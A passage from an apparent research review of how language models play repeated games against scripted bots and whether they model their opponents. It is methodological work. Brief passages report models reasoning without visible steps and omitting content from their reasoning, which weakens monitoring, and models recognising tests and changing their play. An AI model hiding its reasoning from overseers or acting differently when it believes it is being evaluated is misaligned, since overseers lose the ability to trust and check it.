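Knowing the bot's exact probabilities is therefore worth only about 0.18 points a round in these games. Llama could have gained much more just by comparing the payoffs in its prompt. The calculation shows that Llama chose its moves badly, but not that its main failure was ignoring what it had inferred about its opponent.

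Part of the problem was that Llama preferred the letter A. It often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was the best response to its decoded belief, but gave B a much lower probability when B was. Llama still preferred A after the researchers swapped the labels. Since each letter is equally likely to be the better move, always answering A does no better on average than playing at random.

Sobotka and colleagues also put the decoded belief into the prompt. This reduced the letter bias and changed the models' moves considerably, but did not consistently raise their payoffs.

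GPT-5.4 mini, tested without written reasoning, did much better. A best response to its own stated beliefs would have improved its expected payoff in only 8.5% of games with two moves, but in 28.1% of games with three. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing, mostly avoided the letter bias.

### Good play when the opponent's type is hard to decode

If models identify their opponent before they choose a move, they should play best when its type is easiest to decode. Sobotka and colleagues tested this by making the type progressively harder to infer:

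- In the easiest condition, the prompt gave each candidate bot's probabilities.
- In the next, each candidate had different probabilities in "blue" and "red" rounds.
- In the hardest, the prompt gave only two sets of payoffs, and the model had to work out the equilibrium strategy that each implied.

The probes' accuracy fell from above 75% in the easiest condition to below 65% in the next, and in the hardest it was sometimes close to chance. The rate at which the models chose a best response also fell at first, but in the hardest condition it rose to 94% for Llama and 86% for Qwen, higher than in the easiest.

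The researchers suggest that in the hardest condition the models responded directly to the history and payoffs without identifying the opponent's type. If so, failing to decode the type from a model does not show that the model is ignoring its opponent.

The high scores may also be an artefact. The example payoffs for this condition come from zero-sum games in which the equilibrium strategy mixes both moves. If the opponent plays this strategy exactly, A and B are equally good for the agent, just as every move is equally good against a random player in rock-paper-scissors. Both moves are then best responses, so the score depends on how the experimenter's program breaks ties. If the program always picked the first move as the best response, Llama's preference for A could produce a score like 94% without any inference about the opponent.

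### Altering the hidden state

A more direct test of whether a model uses information about its opponent is to alter that information and see whether the model's move changes. Sobotka and colleagues did this by steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden state while the model runs. They kept the prompt the same and used the probe's weights, multiplied by a constant, as the vector to shift the decoded belief towards a different bot.

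They then compared the model's move probabilities with those it produced when it really faced the other bot. Steering brought the model's play closer to those probabilities in about 70% of 300 trials, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In the larger version of Kuhn poker, steering gpt-oss worked about as often as chance.

The 70% result suggests that the decoded information affects the moves, but not reliably. The models may make little use of what they have inferred, or they may use a different representation from the one the probe found. Sobotka and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

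The steered play could also have matched the target without the model choosing a best response. Steering towards "the bot plays A" might simply make the model more likely to write the letter A, and a history full of As might have the same effect.

An experimenter could test this explanation by changing the payoffs. The best response to a bot that plays A is A under some payoffs and B under others, so the same steering vector should make the model play A more often in the first case and B more often in the second. In rock-paper-scissors, steering towards a belief that the opponent will play rock should produce more paper under the usual rules and more scissors when the rules are reversed. Random vectors of the same size would be a useful control, because any large disturbance to the hidden state might change the move.

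### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models now write out their reasoning before they choose a move, and this text often discusses the opponent. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert and colleagues tested how the text relates to play in a distilled 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The model played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against five kinds of bot, with 50 games of 30 rounds against each.

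The researchers cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and asked it to identify the opponent's strategy and choose a move. Before any reasoning, the model correctly identified the unconditional cooperator in 2% of rounds. After the full reasoning, it did so in 88%, and the average probability it gave to the best move rose from 0.27 to 0.83.

The model's belief about the opponent tended to change before its choice of move did. In a typical round against the unconditional cooperator, the belief settled 40% of the way through the text and the move only near the end. This is consistent with the belief shaping the move, but the timing alone cannot prove it, because rereading the history could have changed both.

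Reasoning did not always help. Against tit-for-tat, it lowered the average probability the model gave the best move from 0.71 to 0.35. Against the random player, the model gave the best move a probability of 0.87, even though it identified its opponent in only 26% of rounds. Guessing among the five options would have been right in 20%.

The text also leaves things out. Tirapongprasert and colleagues estimated which words a model's hidden states disposed it to produce, whether or not it wrote them. In 71% of rounds, words related to punishment were among the top 20 candidates at some point but never appeared in the text. This criterion is lenient because each round has many points, with 20 candidates at each. The researchers also didn't alter these hidden concepts to see whether the moves changed.

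Current models can do far more without writing anything down. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to a Chinese news article about AISI's tests, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they often fail to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

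The trend is likely to continue. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and others at OpenAI, 2026) found that models get better at reasoning without written steps as they get better at predicting text.

Detecting that the rock bot favours rock is much easier than solving a 40-minute mathematics problem. A current model could detect this and choose paper without mentioning the opponent, so not mentioning it is very weak evidence that the model isn't modelling its opponent.

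A mention of the opponent isn't proof of modelling either, because a model can choose a move for one reason and write down another. The text is better evidence when it contains details that an experimenter can check, such as a correct count of the bot's moves. The experimenter can also edit the text. If a model facing the rock bot writes that its opponent usually plays rock, the experimenter could change "rock" to "paper" and let the model continue. If it then plays scissors, the sentence affected its move. If it still plays paper, it may have noticed that the sentence contradicts the history, or the sentence may never have mattered. Changing the history to match would help distinguish these two explanations, because a model that relies on either the sentence or the history should then switch to scissors.

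## Can the strategy behind the moves be recovered by fitting models to them?

A record of an agent's moves is evidence about how it chooses them. A researcher can write several candidate strategies as small programs, have each one predict every move from the rounds before it, and see which predicts best. This doesn't require access to hidden states or asking the agent questions that might change its play, so it works on closed models and old recordings. But it only compares the candidates the researcher wrote, and different candidates sometimes predict the same moves.

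### Two learning rules

A fixed habit predicts the same probabilities in every round, and a reactive rule predicts each move from the last round or two. A learner also needs an update rule. A reward learner keeps a value *V* for each of its own moves. After playing move *a* and receiving payoff *R*, it updates only that move's value:

*V*(*a*) ← *V*(*a*) + *η*(*R* − *V*(*a*)).

The learning rate *η*, between 0 and 1, sets how much the newest result counts. A belief learner instead keeps a probability *P*(*m*) for each move *m* the opponent might make, and updates all three:

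*P*(*m*) ← *P*(*m*) + *η*(*x*<sub>*m*</sub> − *P*(*m*)),

where *x*<sub>*m*</sub> is 1 for the move the opponent has just made and 0 for the other two. It then calculates the expected payoff of each of its own moves, such as *P*(rock) − *P*(scissors) for paper. The tally-keeper is a belief learner whose learning rate shrinks during the match so that all rounds count equally.

Suppose an agent has played scissors, rock and rock while its opponent played paper, rock and rock. The agent won the first round and tied the other two. With *η* = 0.5, starting values of zero and starting beliefs of one third, the two learners now rate the moves as follows:

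| Next move | Reward learner's value | Belief learner's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −0.125 |
| Paper | 0 | 0.75 |
| Scissors | 0.5 | −0.625 |

The reward learner favours scissors, the only move that has won. The opponent has just played rock twice, so the belief learner favours paper, which the agent has never tried.

Players don't always choose the move they rate highest, so researchers usually make each move's probability proportional to exp(*β* × rating), where a larger *β* makes the highest-rated move more likely. With *β* = 3, the belief learner plays paper 92% of the time and the reward learner 15%. If the agent now plays paper, that move favours belief learning by about 6 to 1.

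The distinction disappears if the reward learner also updates the moves it didn't play, using what they would have earned. After the same three rounds, its values are −0.125, 0.75 and −0.625, the same as the belief learner's. The two learners' values match after any history, so no record of moves under fixed payoffs can separate them.

### Can the procedure find the right answer?

A candidate model with more adjustable parameters can fit recorded moves better just by matching random variation in them. Researchers therefore fit the parameters on some matches and test the predictions on others, or penalise each model for its complexity. They should hold out whole matches rather than single rounds.

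Even then, the fitting procedure may be unable to tell the candidate models apart. To test this with model recovery, the researcher has each candidate play the same bots for the same number of rounds, fits every candidate to each set of simulated moves, and counts how often the procedure picks the candidate that produced them.

The rock-paper-scissors bots show why recovery can fail. Once the learners have settled, these pairs of candidates favour different moves in the following number of rounds out of 100:

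| Pair of candidates | Against the rock bot | Against the scissors bot |
|---|---|---|
| Always paper, and tally-keeper | 0 | 100 |
| Always paper, and beating the last move | 40 | 80 |
| Tally-keeper, and beating the last move | 40 | 40 |
| Tally-keeper, and reward learner | 0 | 0 |

Only rounds in which two candidate strategies favour different moves help to tell them apart. Suppose each candidate plays its favoured move 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The researcher can then pick the right candidate about 94% of the time from three such rounds, and 98% of the time from five. Without any such rounds, the researcher can only guess, however long the match is. To tell the tally-keeper from the reward learner, the researcher needs the early rounds, or a change of opponent or payoffs during the match.

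Parameter recovery is a different check, which shows that the procedure can recover a learning rate once the researcher has chosen the right model, but not that the procedure can identify the right model.

### People against fifteen bots

Psychologists built the main set of opponents for this kind of work. In *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents*, Brockbank and Vul (2021) had 192 students each play 300 rounds against one of eight adaptive bots. Each bot tracked one kind of regularity in the student's moves, used it to predict the next move, and played the move that would beat it.

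Two of these bots kept only three counts, such as how often the student repeated a move or changed it in either direction. Most students beat them (17 of 21 against one bot and 22 of 26 against the other). Three other bots kept 27 counts, covering combinations of earlier moves and results, and they beat the students on average. Few students even broke even against the two strongest (4 of 20 against one and 4 of 26 against the other). To beat an adaptive bot, a player has to notice how it exploits the player's habits, and these students could do that only when the habits were simple.

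Brockbank and Vul (2024), in *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior*, also studied the seven bots with stable patterns. Cross and colleagues give the win rates of the 218 people who played these bots, for which chance is 33.3%.

| What the bot's next move depends on | People's win rate |
|---|---|
| Its own or the player's previous move (four bots) | 57.9% to 66.5% |
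| Its previous move and the last result (two bots) | 41.3% and 39.7% |
| Its last two moves and the last result (one bot) | 34.1% |

### Language models against the same bots

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs*, by Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, tested four language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 and the open-weight GPT OSS 120B) against all fifteen bots. Each model played 20 matches of 300 rounds against each bot, making 90,000 moves per model. The matches took place in late 2025, and newer models have since replaced these four.

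The two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 won more often than people overall. Their advantage was clearest against the two bots that respond to the last result, against which people did only slightly better than chance. Nobody beat the most complex of the seven stable bots. These three models also outscored people against every adaptive bot, but they barely beat chance against the two hardest. People lost to those two more often than they won. GPT OSS 120B did worse than people, and its win rate fell as matches went on.

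The three stronger models also approached their best win rates much sooner than people did, although people eventually reached similar rates. The models may have learned faster partly because every prompt contained the full history, which people had to remember. The prompt also told the models to "consider the opponent's strategy".

### Searching for a program

Wang and colleagues searched for candidate programs rather than using a fixed list. They used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and the ones that score well are kept. The search started from a program that plays each move with probability one third. Programs scored higher for predicting the moves accurately and for being short and simple. The researchers ran the search on half of the matches and evaluated the resulting programs on the other half. They then chose the simplest of the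 programs that predicted almost as well as the best one.

The programs predicted every type of player's moves better than a standard learning model from behavioural economics. They matched a neural network at predicting people and GPT OSS 120B, and did better than it on the other three language models. A program's score is the typical probability it gave to the move the player made. The program for Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.491, while pure guessing would score 0.333.

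All the programs combine values learned from reward with a record of the opponent's moves. Their published code differs as follows:

| Player | The values depend on | Learns what unplayed moves would have earned | Record of the opponent's moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Own last move and the opponent's recent moves | No | How often it plays each move |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | Both players' last moves | Yes | How often each move follows its previous one |
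| GPT 5.1 | Both players' last moves | Yes | How often each move follows its previous two |
| GPT OSS 120B | Nothing | No | How often it plays each move |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the stronger models win more because they keep more complex models of their opponents. Their main evidence is in the last column, where the human program has three numbers for the opponent and Gemini 2.5 Pro's has a three-by-three table.

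That table can't be the whole explanation, though. The models gained most over people against two bots that respond to the last result, so the bots' next move depends on what both players just did. Gemini's table of the opponent's moves leaves out Gemini's own last move, so only the program's table of values, which uses both players' moves, can represent the bots' rule.

The values may also explain why the models learned faster. Gemini's program updates the values of all three moves after each round, while the human program updates only the value of the move it played. As the three-round example showed, a learner that updates every move learns much like a belief learner. Gemini's values therefore work like a second opponent model, with separate beliefs for each pair of last moves. This still supports the claim that Gemini uses more information about its opponent than people do, but it uses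 that information in a different part of the program. Removing each part in turn and refitting the rest would show which one matters.

The paper's description of people also differs from its code. In the paper, the human program is described as forecasting the opponent's next move and choosing the best response. In the code, the program uses the record of the opponent's moves only to select which learned values to use, and it never calculates a best response from the payoffs. It therefore has an implicit opponent model but makes no forecast.

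The broad contrast between people and the stronger models deserves more weight than the exact differences between the programs. The human program predicted the models' moves significantly worse than their own programs did, and the models' programs predicted people's moves significantly worse than the human program did. But exchanging programs among the two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 lowered the score by at most 0.017. The data therefore provide little evidence about whether one of these models remembers one previous move or two.

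The human program also describes an average, because the researchers fitted one set of parameters to everyone. A mixture of people with different elaborate strategies could look like one player with a simple strategy.

The search was also biased. Its instructions told the language model writing the programs to act as an expert in behavioural game theory and to model human behaviour. For people and Gemini 2.5 Pro, reward learning appeared in nearly all the programs that the researchers checked, and opponent modelling in most of those that fitted well. Both are standard ideas in that field, so finding them is weaker evidence that the players used them than if the search had started without them. Model recovery could measure this bias. If AlphaEvolve also produced programs that record the opponent's moves when the data came from a pure reward learner, finding such programs for Gemini would be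 little evidence that it models its opponent.

### Adding recursive reasoning

None of these programs considers what the opponent expects the player to do. Sohail and colleagues included candidates that do. In one of their two games, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The agent played the employee for 150 rounds. If *P* is its probability that the employer won't inspect, one candidate, called influence learning, updates it as

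*P* ← *P* + *η*(*x* − *P*) + *κ*(*y* − *Q*).

Here *x* is 1 if the employer didn't inspect, *y* is 1 if the agent worked, and *Q* is the agent's estimate of how likely the employer thought the agent was to work. An agent that worked when the employer expected shirking will therefore expect fewer inspections. With *κ* = 0, the rule becomes ordinary belief learning.

Influence learning best predicted the moves of people and of GPT-5. DeepSeek's chat model and GPT-4.1 looked like reward learners until they were prompted to predict the employer's choice, after which DeepSeek looked like a belief learner and GPT-4.1 like an influence learner.

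This apparent change in strategy may simply reflect how the second condition was run. The paper says in one place that the model makes a prediction and then chooses its move, and in another that the prediction itself determines the move. If software turned predictions into best responses, a model based on beliefs would fit the moves better even without a change in strategy.

Sohail and colleagues also simulated play with the best-fitting models to see whether they behaved like the agents, which is a much harder test than predicting one move at a time. The reward-learning model for DeepSeek worked in 66% of rounds, while DeepSeek itself worked in 1.4%. The model for GPT-4.1 worked in 59%, compared with 4.8% for the agent. Both agents almost always shirked, and reward learning didn't usefully describe either of them, although it fit better than the other models tested. The model for GPT-5 came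 close to the agent's rate of working and payoff, but it changed its choice in 43% of rounds, compared with 53% for GPT-5.

A sophisticated learning model can be the best description of an agent's moves even when the agent's beliefs are inaccurate. Influence learning described Gemini 2.0 Flash's moves best, but when Gemini was asked for predictions, it was right less often than chance.

In rock-paper-scissors, where GPT-5 outscored people, the top-ranked model of GPT-5's play was again one of recursive reasoning. A more flexible recursive model fitted the moves about equally well but ranked lower because it was penalised for having five parameters instead of three. Both models involve reasoning about the opponent, so that broad conclusion doesn't depend on the penalty. The researchers then used the five-parameter model to estimate how often each GPT-5 agent had correctly adapted to its opponent's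 level of reasoning. Agents estimated to have adapted more often did not score significantly higher (correlation 0.12), so the estimated beliefs don't yet explain the payoffs.

These results seem to conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, whose program for GPT 5.1 has no recursion, but the two studies used different opponents. Wang and colleagues fitted one program to matches against all fifteen bots, seven of which ignore what the player is likely to do. Only the simplest of Sohail and colleagues' three rock-paper-scissors opponents ignored this. The most sophisticated also considered what the agent expected it to play, which may have given the agents more to gain from recursion. A fitted strategy describes how an agent played against particular opponents, and the agent may play differently against others.

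### The same opponent under another description

If players reason about an opponent's beliefs, describing the opponent as a machine might stop them. *The Social Bayesian Brain* (Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau, 2014) tested this with 26 people. In one condition, participants believed they were playing hide-and-seek against each other. In the other, they chose between two slot machines. In both, they actually faced the same four programs for 60 rounds each and saw the same kind of feedback.

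The first program chose at random with a 65% preference for one option. The second was a belief learner. The third predicted the participant by assuming the participant was a belief learner, and the fourth reasoned one level further.

On average, participants finished 1.79 points ahead in hide-and-seek and 1.28 behind on the slot machines. Recursive models explained their choices best only in the hide-and-seek version. Against the biased random program, where reasoning about beliefs doesn't help, participants did equally well whether the game was described as hide-and-seek or as slot machines. This suggests that they weren't simply trying harder when they thought they had a human opponent.

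Two things weaken the evidence for that last point. The argument depends on the description having a larger effect against the programs that reason about the participant, but its effect did not differ significantly between opponents (*p* = 0.35). Everyone also played hide-and-seek before the slot machines, so tiredness could have contributed.

Other measures of social reasoning have been poor predictors of performance in these games. Devaine and colleagues found that scores on seven other tests, including several of theory of mind, did not predict participants' earnings. In *Exploring the Role of Theory of Mind in Human Decision Making*, Nguyen, Flagg and Gonzalez (2025) found that only recursive thinking was even moderately related to success at rock-paper-scissors.

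Researchers can run a cleaner version of the same test on language models, because every match can start from an empty history. The prompt would describe the bot as an opponent in half of the matches and as a machine in the rest, with identical feedback in both conditions. A difference between the conditions against bots that predict the agent, but not against the rock bot, would suggest that the agent reasons about the bot's beliefs when the prompt calls it an opponent.

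### Predicting the moves and explaining them

The main objection to model fitting is that a program can predict an agent's moves without being the program the agent runs. Wang and colleagues accept this and call their programs hypotheses. They checked that the programs reproduced the players' win rates, but they did this by replaying recorded matches and supplying the real history before every move. A program that drifts from the agent's behaviour in live play could still pass that check.

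The best reply is that a fitted program makes predictions about matches that nobody has played yet. For example, researchers could test the models against a new bot that usually plays whatever beats its own move from two rounds earlier. GPT 5.1's program tracks the opponent's last two moves and Gemini's tracks only the last one, so GPT 5.1 should do better. If Gemini did equally well, its program would be missing something. For an open-weight model such as GPT OSS 120B, researchers could also look for the program's running estimates in the hidden states and alter them.

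Cross and colleagues' work shows how such a prediction can arise. They used their language-model agent, built on GPT-4o, as a model of human players. It won about as often as people did against six of the seven stable bots. When the researchers told it each bot's rule, it won more than 80% of its rounds against six of the seven. If people are like the agent, they lose to the complex bots because they don't think of the right pattern, and telling them the rule should greatly improve their play. The agent is already known to differ from people against the bot that copies the player's last move, since it lost to that bot and people beat it easily.

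## Which flaws in language-model game studies can pass for opponent modelling?

Even in a sound test, details such as move names, prompt wording or how the software treats unusable answers can make an agent falsely appear to model its opponent, or can hide real modelling.

### Familiar games

Language models' training data includes a great deal about rock-paper-scissors and the prisoner's dilemma, so the models may play these games partly from memory. *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing the rules. It used eight configurations of models from 2024 and 2025, all of which newer models have since replaced.

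Their rock-paper-scissors matches lasted 24 rounds. In one version they reversed the rules, so that scissors beat rock, rock beat paper and paper beat scissors. In another they kept the usual rules but made paper's win over rock worth 3 points instead of 1. The last version reversed the rules and made rock's win over paper worth 3. Against a bot that repeats a fixed cycle of moves, the average scores over five matches were:

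| Model | Usual rules | Reversed rules | One win worth 3 | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, with extended reasoning | 19.2 | −7.2 | 30.6 | −16.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.8 | −7.4 | 13.8 | −12.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.8 | −7.4 | 15.2 | −16.2 |
| Mistral Large | 20.8 | −12.4 | 34.8 | −11.6 |
| Average of all eight configurations | 14.8 | −6.5 | 23.5 | −10.0 |
| Best possible, if the cycle uses each move equally | 24 | 24 | 40 | 40 |

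Reversing the rules lowered the average from 14.8 to −6.5. Random play would have averaged 0, so the models did worse than guessing. They may often have anticipated the bot's next move and chosen the reply that wins under the usual rules. A model that did this in every round would lose all 24, despite predicting every move correctly. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the average under reversed rules rose to 3.6.

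A fixed habit could also explain some of these scores. In one condition, the software asked Mistral Large for five answers and played the most common one. Under the usual rules, the model won all 24 rounds against the cycling bot in both of its matches, including the first round, when it had no history to learn from. With both changes to the rules, it lost every round of both matches, scoring −40 in each. Under the usual rules, it scored 0 twice against a bot that plays whatever beats the agent's previous move.

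A player that always cycles from rock to paper to scissors could produce all three results. It can stay one step ahead of a bot that follows the same cycle, it ties with the bot that counters its last move, and its wins become losses when the rules are reversed. Anyone who saw only the perfect score would probably have credited Mistral with an opponent model.

Making wins with paper worth 3 points is a weaker test with the cycling bot, because a player who knows the bot's next move should give the same reply as before. The change also rewards always choosing paper, which would earn 8 × 3 − 8 × 1 = 16 points, more than DeepSeek R1 or Llama 3.3 earned.

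Georgousis and colleagues altered the prisoner's dilemma by renaming the moves "stag" and "hare", changing the payoffs to those of a stag hunt, or doing both. They report that new names alone made the models much slower to recognise scripted opponents. However, they appear to have swapped the results for "names only" with those for "both changes". In the supposed names-only results, pairs of models that cooperated in all 16 rounds scored 96 points each, or 6 a round. Mutual cooperation pays 4 a round in their prisoner's dilemma and 6 only in their stag hunt. If the two sets of results are swapped back, the new names hardly matter. Against a bot that alternates between defecting and cooperating, the average score was then 56.2 with the usual names and 57.0 with the new ones.

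Their measure of "opponent comprehension" can be met without modelling the opponent. It is the earliest round after which the model earns at least as much as its opponent in 90% of the remaining rounds. A constant defector never earns less than its opponent in a round of the prisoner's dilemma, so by this measure it understands every opponent from round 1. Ties also count. Llama 3.3 was scored as immediately comprehending the rock-paper-scissors bot that counters its last move, yet it averaged 1 point out of a possible 24.

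Chess has the same familiarity problem. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform on which language models play one another at chess, poker and the party game Werewolf. In chess, all the models favoured the Sicilian Defence, so the researchers also started games from 20 popular openings. The rankings hardly changed. But popular openings are also common in training data, so this mainly tests whether a model depends on one favourite opening.

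A better remedy is to invent names for the moves and shuffle the rules between matches. The experimenter should also check that the model picks the right reply under the new rules when told the opponent's next move.

### Familiar opponents

Tit-for-tat is a famous strategy in the prisoner's dilemma, so a model may recognise it after a few rounds and recall the standard advice to cooperate.

Choosing from a list of known types can still be opponent modelling, provided that evidence about this opponent determines the choice. The ideal Bayesian observer does this when it works out which of two known bots it faces. If the words "prisoner's dilemma" are enough to make a model cooperate until the last round, it will do so even against an unconditional cooperator, where constant defection would earn more.

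A model that relies on known types may also misjudge an opponent that resembles one. Suppose a bot defects only after the agent has defected twice in a row. While the agent cooperates, this bot behaves exactly like tit-for-tat, and treating it as tit-for-tat earns 32 points over ten rounds. But the agent can defect every other round without triggering a defection, and once more in the last round, earning 6 × 5 + 4 × 3 = 42. Game theorists know this bot too, so experimenters should also include rules of their own invention, such as defecting whenever the agent's last two moves differed.

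Researchers can make the same mistake when they interpret a model's moves. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, trained classifiers to recognise four standard strategies and applied the best one to games between language models. Because the classifier had no category for unfamiliar strategies, they set aside its low-confidence answers for separate study.

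Their labels may also be reversed. The text defines "Option A" as defection, but in the main payoff table it is the cooperative move, since both players earn 6 if they both choose A and 2 if they both choose B. If the analysis followed the text, it labelled constant cooperators as constant defectors and vice versa. Tit-for-tat results would be mostly unaffected, because a player who copies its opponent still does so when the labels are swapped. Publishing a few raw matches with their payoffs would let readers catch such a mistake.

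### Habits in place of randomness

In matching pennies, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ, so a predictable player loses to an attentive one. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) found that language models without a randomising tool played almost the same move every time. Their choice depended on their own prize and on the order of the moves in the prompt. When they could see their past choices, they alternated, filled quotas or repeated one move.

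Every model could follow prescribed probabilities closely when it had a tool that drew random numbers. But having the tool did not ensure equilibrium play, and some models stopped using it as their own prize grew.

An agent's habits may happen to work well against a bot, and if the opponent is another language model, the opponent's habits can make it easy to beat with a simple reactive rule. Habits can also hide a correct inference, as when an agent realises that its opponent has no weakness and tries to play at random, but fails and produces moves that look like a mistaken attempt at exploitation.

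*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025) separated the decision to randomise from the ability to do it. In the game, each player has seven horses, with speeds from 1 to 7, and races each one once. The faster horse wins the round, and equilibrium play is to choose at random from the remaining horses. Before every move, the software privately offered each model a random choice that it could accept or ignore. Five models, including GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, played ten tournaments against each opponent.

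The weaker models ignored the random choices under every prompt. The stronger models used the random choices more when told in the prompt that random play was the equilibrium. They used them less against weaker models, which Yang interprets as exploiting those models' fixed patterns.

That interpretation is plausible, but Yang's measure records only whether a model accepted the random choice, not whether its own choice was a good reply to that opponent. Models could also have won some rounds by remembering the famous Chinese story the game comes from, which one of the prompts mentioned. In the story, Tian Ji sacrifices his slowest horse to his rival's fastest. That trick wins six rounds out of seven against a player who uses its horses from fastest to slowest. A model could try it against every opponent, and a crossed design would show whether it did.

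In rock-paper-scissors, experimenters can shuffle the order and names of the moves in each match, and offer the option of a random move in the same way. Matches against a random bot will then show any remaining habits.

### What the prompt gives away

A prompt can supply the information that the agent was supposed to infer. It may include the opponent's type, a list of possible strategies or an instruction to exploit the opponent. One such sentence made Pal and colleagues' five models defect constantly.

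Player names can be a less obvious leak. The sample poker hand in *Game Arena* lists the players as "GPT-5 mini" and "Claude Sonnet 4.5", and a model that has read about its opponent could use that reputation before seeing the opponent play. Georgousis and colleagues' software showed the full history but drew attention to the opponent's last move, which may encourage a model simply to react to that move.

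Neutral aliases remove the first leak, the opponent's name. To measure its effect, the experimenter could give some opponents false names and check, for example, whether a model plays the first few hands against GPT-5 mini differently when the prompt calls that opponent o3.

### Invalid answers

Models sometimes name an illegal move or give an answer that the software can't read. If the software plays a random move instead, the score partly reflects those random moves.

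Suppose an agent always answers "scissors" against the rock bot and so loses 0.4 points a round. Unreadable answers are replaced with random moves, which average 0. If 20% of the agent's answers are unreadable without a history, and 50% are unreadable with the longer prompt that includes one, the agent loses 0.32 a round without the history and 0.20 with it. The history appears to improve the score by 0.12 a round, although the agent never used it. Substitution can also hide a real gain. An agent that always finds the best response, but whose answers are unreadable a quarter of the time, earns 0.3 instead of 0.4.

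The rate of invalid answers can depend on the opponent. In the chess games of Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, models needed more retries against stronger opponents. The best models averaged fewer than 0.2 retries a game, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five. A model that failed four times in a row lost the game. In poker, a second illegal action in a row counted as a check, or as a fold if the player faced a bet. A model that produces more illegal actions when an opponent bets heavily would therefore fold more often against aggressive opponents, which could look like a deliberate adjustment.

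When a language model gives an invalid answer, asking it again is better than substituting a move. Georgousis and colleagues asked again, and more than 99% of answers were valid for every model. Experimenters should also report the rate of invalid answers separately for each opponent and condition, and leave substituted moves out of any model they fit to the agent's choices.

### Matches that repeat one another

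If a bot follows a fixed sequence and a model nearly always gives the same answer to the same prompt, every match will be almost the same. Against Georgousis and colleagues' cycling bot, Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extended reasoning and a step-by-step prompt scored exactly 21 in all five matches. These five matches may contain little more information than one, even though their standard deviation of zero suggests great precision.

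Counting rounds instead of games makes the problem worse. Huynh and colleagues describe 40 ten-round games as 400 decisions per setting. Suppose a player either cooperates in every round of a game or defects in every round, with equal probability. The standard error of the cooperation rate is then 7.9 percentage points, but treating the 400 decisions as independent would give 2.5.

Bots that draw their moves at random give each match a different history, and shuffling the move names adds more variety. The experimenter should still count the distinct histories and use whole matches as the unit in the sample-size calculation.

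### Models that notice the test

A hundred rounds of rock-paper-scissors with a score after each one is so unlike an ordinary conversation that a model may infer it is in an experiment and that its opponent is a simple program. It could then look for a repeated move or a short cycle from the start. This inference comes from the setting, and it would help against most scripted bots. A prompt that names two language models as the players, like the one in *Game Arena*, makes the experiment especially easy to recognise.

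Recognition could also lower a score. A model might cooperate to make a good impression, or avoid exploiting an opponent because it treats the game as a test of its honesty.

The crossed design limits this problem, because a model that plays more cautiously or more aggressively against every bot gains nothing in the contrast. The bots that differ only in the order of their moves are still needed to detect reactive rules. The experimenter can also vary the cover story without changing the game, as Devaine and colleagues did with people.

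### Kaggle Game Arena poker

The poker competition on *Game Arena*, designed to measure how well models adapt to their opponents, avoids several of these flaws. Ten models from early 2026 or earlier played two-player Texas hold'em. Each pair played 20,000 hands, for a total of 900,000 across the 45 pairings.

The models played hands in episodes of 100. During an episode, each model could read the complete history of earlier hands, and the software revealed both players' private cards after every hand, even if one player had folded. This gives a model far more information than ordinary poker does. The system prompt instructed models to play the equilibrium strategy by default and deviate only to exploit the opponent's tendencies.

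The researchers also mirrored the deals by playing each 100-hand sequence twice and swapping the players' seats and cards the second time. A player who got good cards in the first episode had to play against them in the second, so much of the luck cancels out. Mirroring makes it easier to tell which player did better, but it can't show why.

| Model | Big blinds won per 100 hands | 95% confidence interval |
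|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46.6 | 40 to 54 |
| o3 | 29.7 | 22 to 38 |
| Grok 4 | 27.1 | 15 to 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.6 | 12 to 24 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | −15.2 | −19 to −11 |
| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 | −103 to −87 |

GPT-5.2 came first and won more than half of its matches against every opponent. Either good opponent modelling or better generic play could produce that result, especially against GPT-5 mini, which made many losing moves. GPT-5 mini lost 94.9 big blinds per 100 hands, whereas a player that folds every hand loses at most 75, because it alternately posts half a big blind and a whole one. GPT-5 mini accounted for 68% of the total lost by the four losing models, and its losses added an average of 10.5 big blinds per 100 hands to the overall results of the other nine models.

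The results for each pair don't isolate opponent modelling either. Grok 4 came third overall but had a winning record in only three of its nine pairings, one of them against GPT-5 mini, where it won 90% of matches. Its profit came mainly from large margins in a few pairings. Grok 4 may have found those opponents' weaknesses, or it may have played aggressively against everyone, which can win a lot from weak players and lose a little to strong ones. It re-raised 57% of the time when facing an opening raise, compared with 35% for GPT-5.2, which had the next highest rate.

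A model told to depart from equilibrium only to exploit its opponent will also depart by mistake if it doesn't know the equilibrium strategy, so a departure doesn't prove opponent modelling. In the *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, every language model lost to a near-equilibrium program, so mistakes are common. The prompt also required models to explain their moves, and their comments about the opponent's tendencies may only reflect the instruction to look for them.

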